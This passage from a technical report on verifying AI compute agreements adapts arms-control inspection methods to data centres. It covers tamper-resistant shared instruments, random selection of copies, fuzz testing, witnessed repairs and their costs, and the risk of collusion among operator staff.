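These sensors raise a problem that arms-control inspectors have faced for decades. The verifier needs to know that the instrument reports accurately, and the host, whose site it is, needs to know that it doesn't leak secrets. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call the verifier's check authentication and the host's check certification. Each is fairly easy alone, but the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, and whoever goes last could alter it.

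The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons set out how each side could check the neutron detectors that American and Russian inspectors used on cruise missiles. According to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the inspecting side first gave the host one of each item to examine, and the host had 30 days to decide whether to permit the model. The sets the inspectors would use then went to their point of entry, where the host had five days to partly dismantle them, with the inspectors present and without damaging them. The inspectors then tested the sets and stored up to three in containers they had supplied.

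On a later visit, inspectors checked the containers for tampering, chose a set and tested it with a known radiation source. The detector's sensitivity had to be within 15% of its laboratory value. The host's escorts took the measurements while the inspectors watched. New START, the 2010 successor treaty, kept shared custody. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host could provide storage under the inspectors' own locks and seals, and nobody could reach the equipment unless both sides were present.

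A neutron detector mostly just counts neutrons, so a simple test is fairly convincing. A network tap is far more complicated, and a compromised one could pass every test. For instruments like this, MacArthur and colleagues propose random selection. Both sides design the instrument together and make sure they understand every part. The host then examines several copies in private. The verifier randomly picks one to use and at least one to take home and dismantle, and both sides seal the rest as spares. This way, the host has checked whichever copy the verifier uses, and the verifier can take apart an apparently identical one.

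The odds depend mainly on how many copies go to the laboratory. Suppose the host secretly alters *m* of *n* copies, and the verifier uses one and dismantles another. The host succeeds if the verifier uses an altered copy and dismantles an honest one, which has probability

(*m*/*n*) × (*n* − *m*)/(*n* − 1)

With four copies, the host has the best chance of succeeding, one in three, if it alters two. Making ten copies only reduces its best chance to 28%, but if the verifier dismantles three of the ten, that chance falls to 13%. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises an alteration in any copy it examines.

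The host can use the same method against a dishonest verifier. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an arrangement for nuclear warheads in which the inspectors supply *n* copies of the instrument, the host destroys all but two in checking them, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. If the inspectors hid a transmitter in one of ten copies, that copy would have a 20% chance of surviving. Destroying eight of every ten copies is affordable for network taps but not for racks of accelerators.

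*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes a tamper test that leaves the equipment intact. The inspector feeds the equipment a secret sequence of random inputs, records the outputs, and then gives the equipment to the host to examine. The two sides later make the treaty measurements together. The host should return the equipment immediately afterwards so that the host cannot undo any changes. The inspector then repeats the sequence and compares the outputs. A hidden function that activates only on a rare trigger could still pass. Tipton's lottery code, for example, behaved normally on all but three dates a year.

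MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to do it in practice is poorly understood. They also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, although the hardest test of the design would come from a party that isn't.

### Sharing the operator's own instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sometimes has to share instruments with the plants it inspects. Automated nuclear plants need expensive instruments inside their process lines, and sharing them may be the only practical option, according to *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009). The shared equipment stays under IAEA or joint seals, and the operator can't open it without the agency present. The agency must approve and install every software patch.

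The operator shouldn't see the verifier's measurement before making its own declaration, because it could adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors. It also shouldn't learn immediately when a seal or sensor fails, since that would be a good time to tamper. A data-centre operator would therefore need to report its chip counts before seeing the verifier's, and should not have a live display of which cameras are working.

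Tolk and Zendel say that operators often respond to these limits by asking, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that the trust operators want would often let those operators alter the equipment or data. They assume the adversary has a state's resources, knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can practise on a copy, and can manufacture exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures.

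Shared equipment would suit power metering in a data centre better than the main network link, because a failed meter can wait a day for an inspector, while a failed device on the link can stop everything behind it. For the link, the site would need sealed spares and someone from the verifier's side on call. Tolk and Zendel also warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and sometimes impossible, which is a strong reason to involve verifiers before a data centre is built.

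### What the procedure costs

The direct loss of computing time from waiting is small. If the full procedure adds two hours to each of 18 daily repairs, and only the four accelerators in the tray are idle, the cluster loses 0.006% of its computing time. If the whole rack of 72 has to stop, it loses 0.1%. If the witness has to travel and the rack is idle for 12 hours per repair, the loss rises to 0.65%. Witnesses should therefore work at the site, though this makes it harder to keep them independent.

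If each repair takes three hours of a witness's time, the repairs would require 54 hours a day, or about 11 full-time witnesses after allowing for weekends and holidays. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2.2 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $3 billion spent on the accelerators. Finding suitable people may be harder than paying them, because covering the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch counted would take more than 2,000 witnesses who understand the hardware and have no tie to the operator.

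Confidentiality will probably cause more disputes than cost will. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, so a witness inspecting an unplugged tray shouldn't see any model weights. But the witness would learn the cluster's layout, and months of tickets would reveal how often its chips fail, which the manufacturer may want to hide. The operator can send hashes of the tickets and reveal only the tickets the verifier challenges. The photographs can stay on site, provided the verifier holds their hashes.

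### When both people have the same boss

A two-person rule assumes that the two people are independent. If each has a 1% chance of agreeing to tamper, the chance that both will is 1 in 10,000. If one employer can order both of them to do it, the chance is whatever the chance is that the employer gives the order. Between these extremes, with *p* as each person's chance and *r* as the correlation between them,

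P(both) = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and two colleagues who share a manager, a canteen and a bonus scheme could easily be that correlated.

Splitting work between companies protects a cloud customer much more than a treaty partner. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when one company makes the hardware and another operates it, though cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. Cankaya plans for a prover made up of a government and all its domestic companies acting together. A technician from the operator, an engineer from the manufacturer and a guard from a security firm then count as one person. Similarly, if one government controls three of the five organisations that hold key shares, the 1-in-13,000 risk figure no longer applies.

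A technician who follows a government's orders can also expect its protection, so the remaining deterrent is what the government would lose if its partners found out.

The witness therefore has to answer to another state, and preferably work alongside someone from a third state. The host has a similar worry about the verifier's staff, and Cankaya suggests it could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other. Witnesses should also rotate at short notice, because someone who spends three years in a small town with the same technicians will make friends, and may marry or fall into debt.

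The host may try to choose which inspectors witness repairs. New START's annex let a host have an inspector recalled if the inspector faced criminal charges there or had broken the inspection rules. A government that directs its prosecutors could use such a rule to remove thorough inspectors. A treaty can't reasonably take away the host's right to object to an inspector, but it could require a replacement to arrive before repairs continue.

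If everyone on the operator's side is colluding, the ticket may be false and the fault invented. The verifier can still rely on what its own people and equipment contributed: the witness, the seals, the random choice of a spare, the fresh challenge and the later reopening. If the chip's manufacturer is also colluding, the challenge is in doubt too, for the reasons in section 4. The verifier must then rely on physical examination and on evidence from outside the chip, such as the traffic records in section 6.
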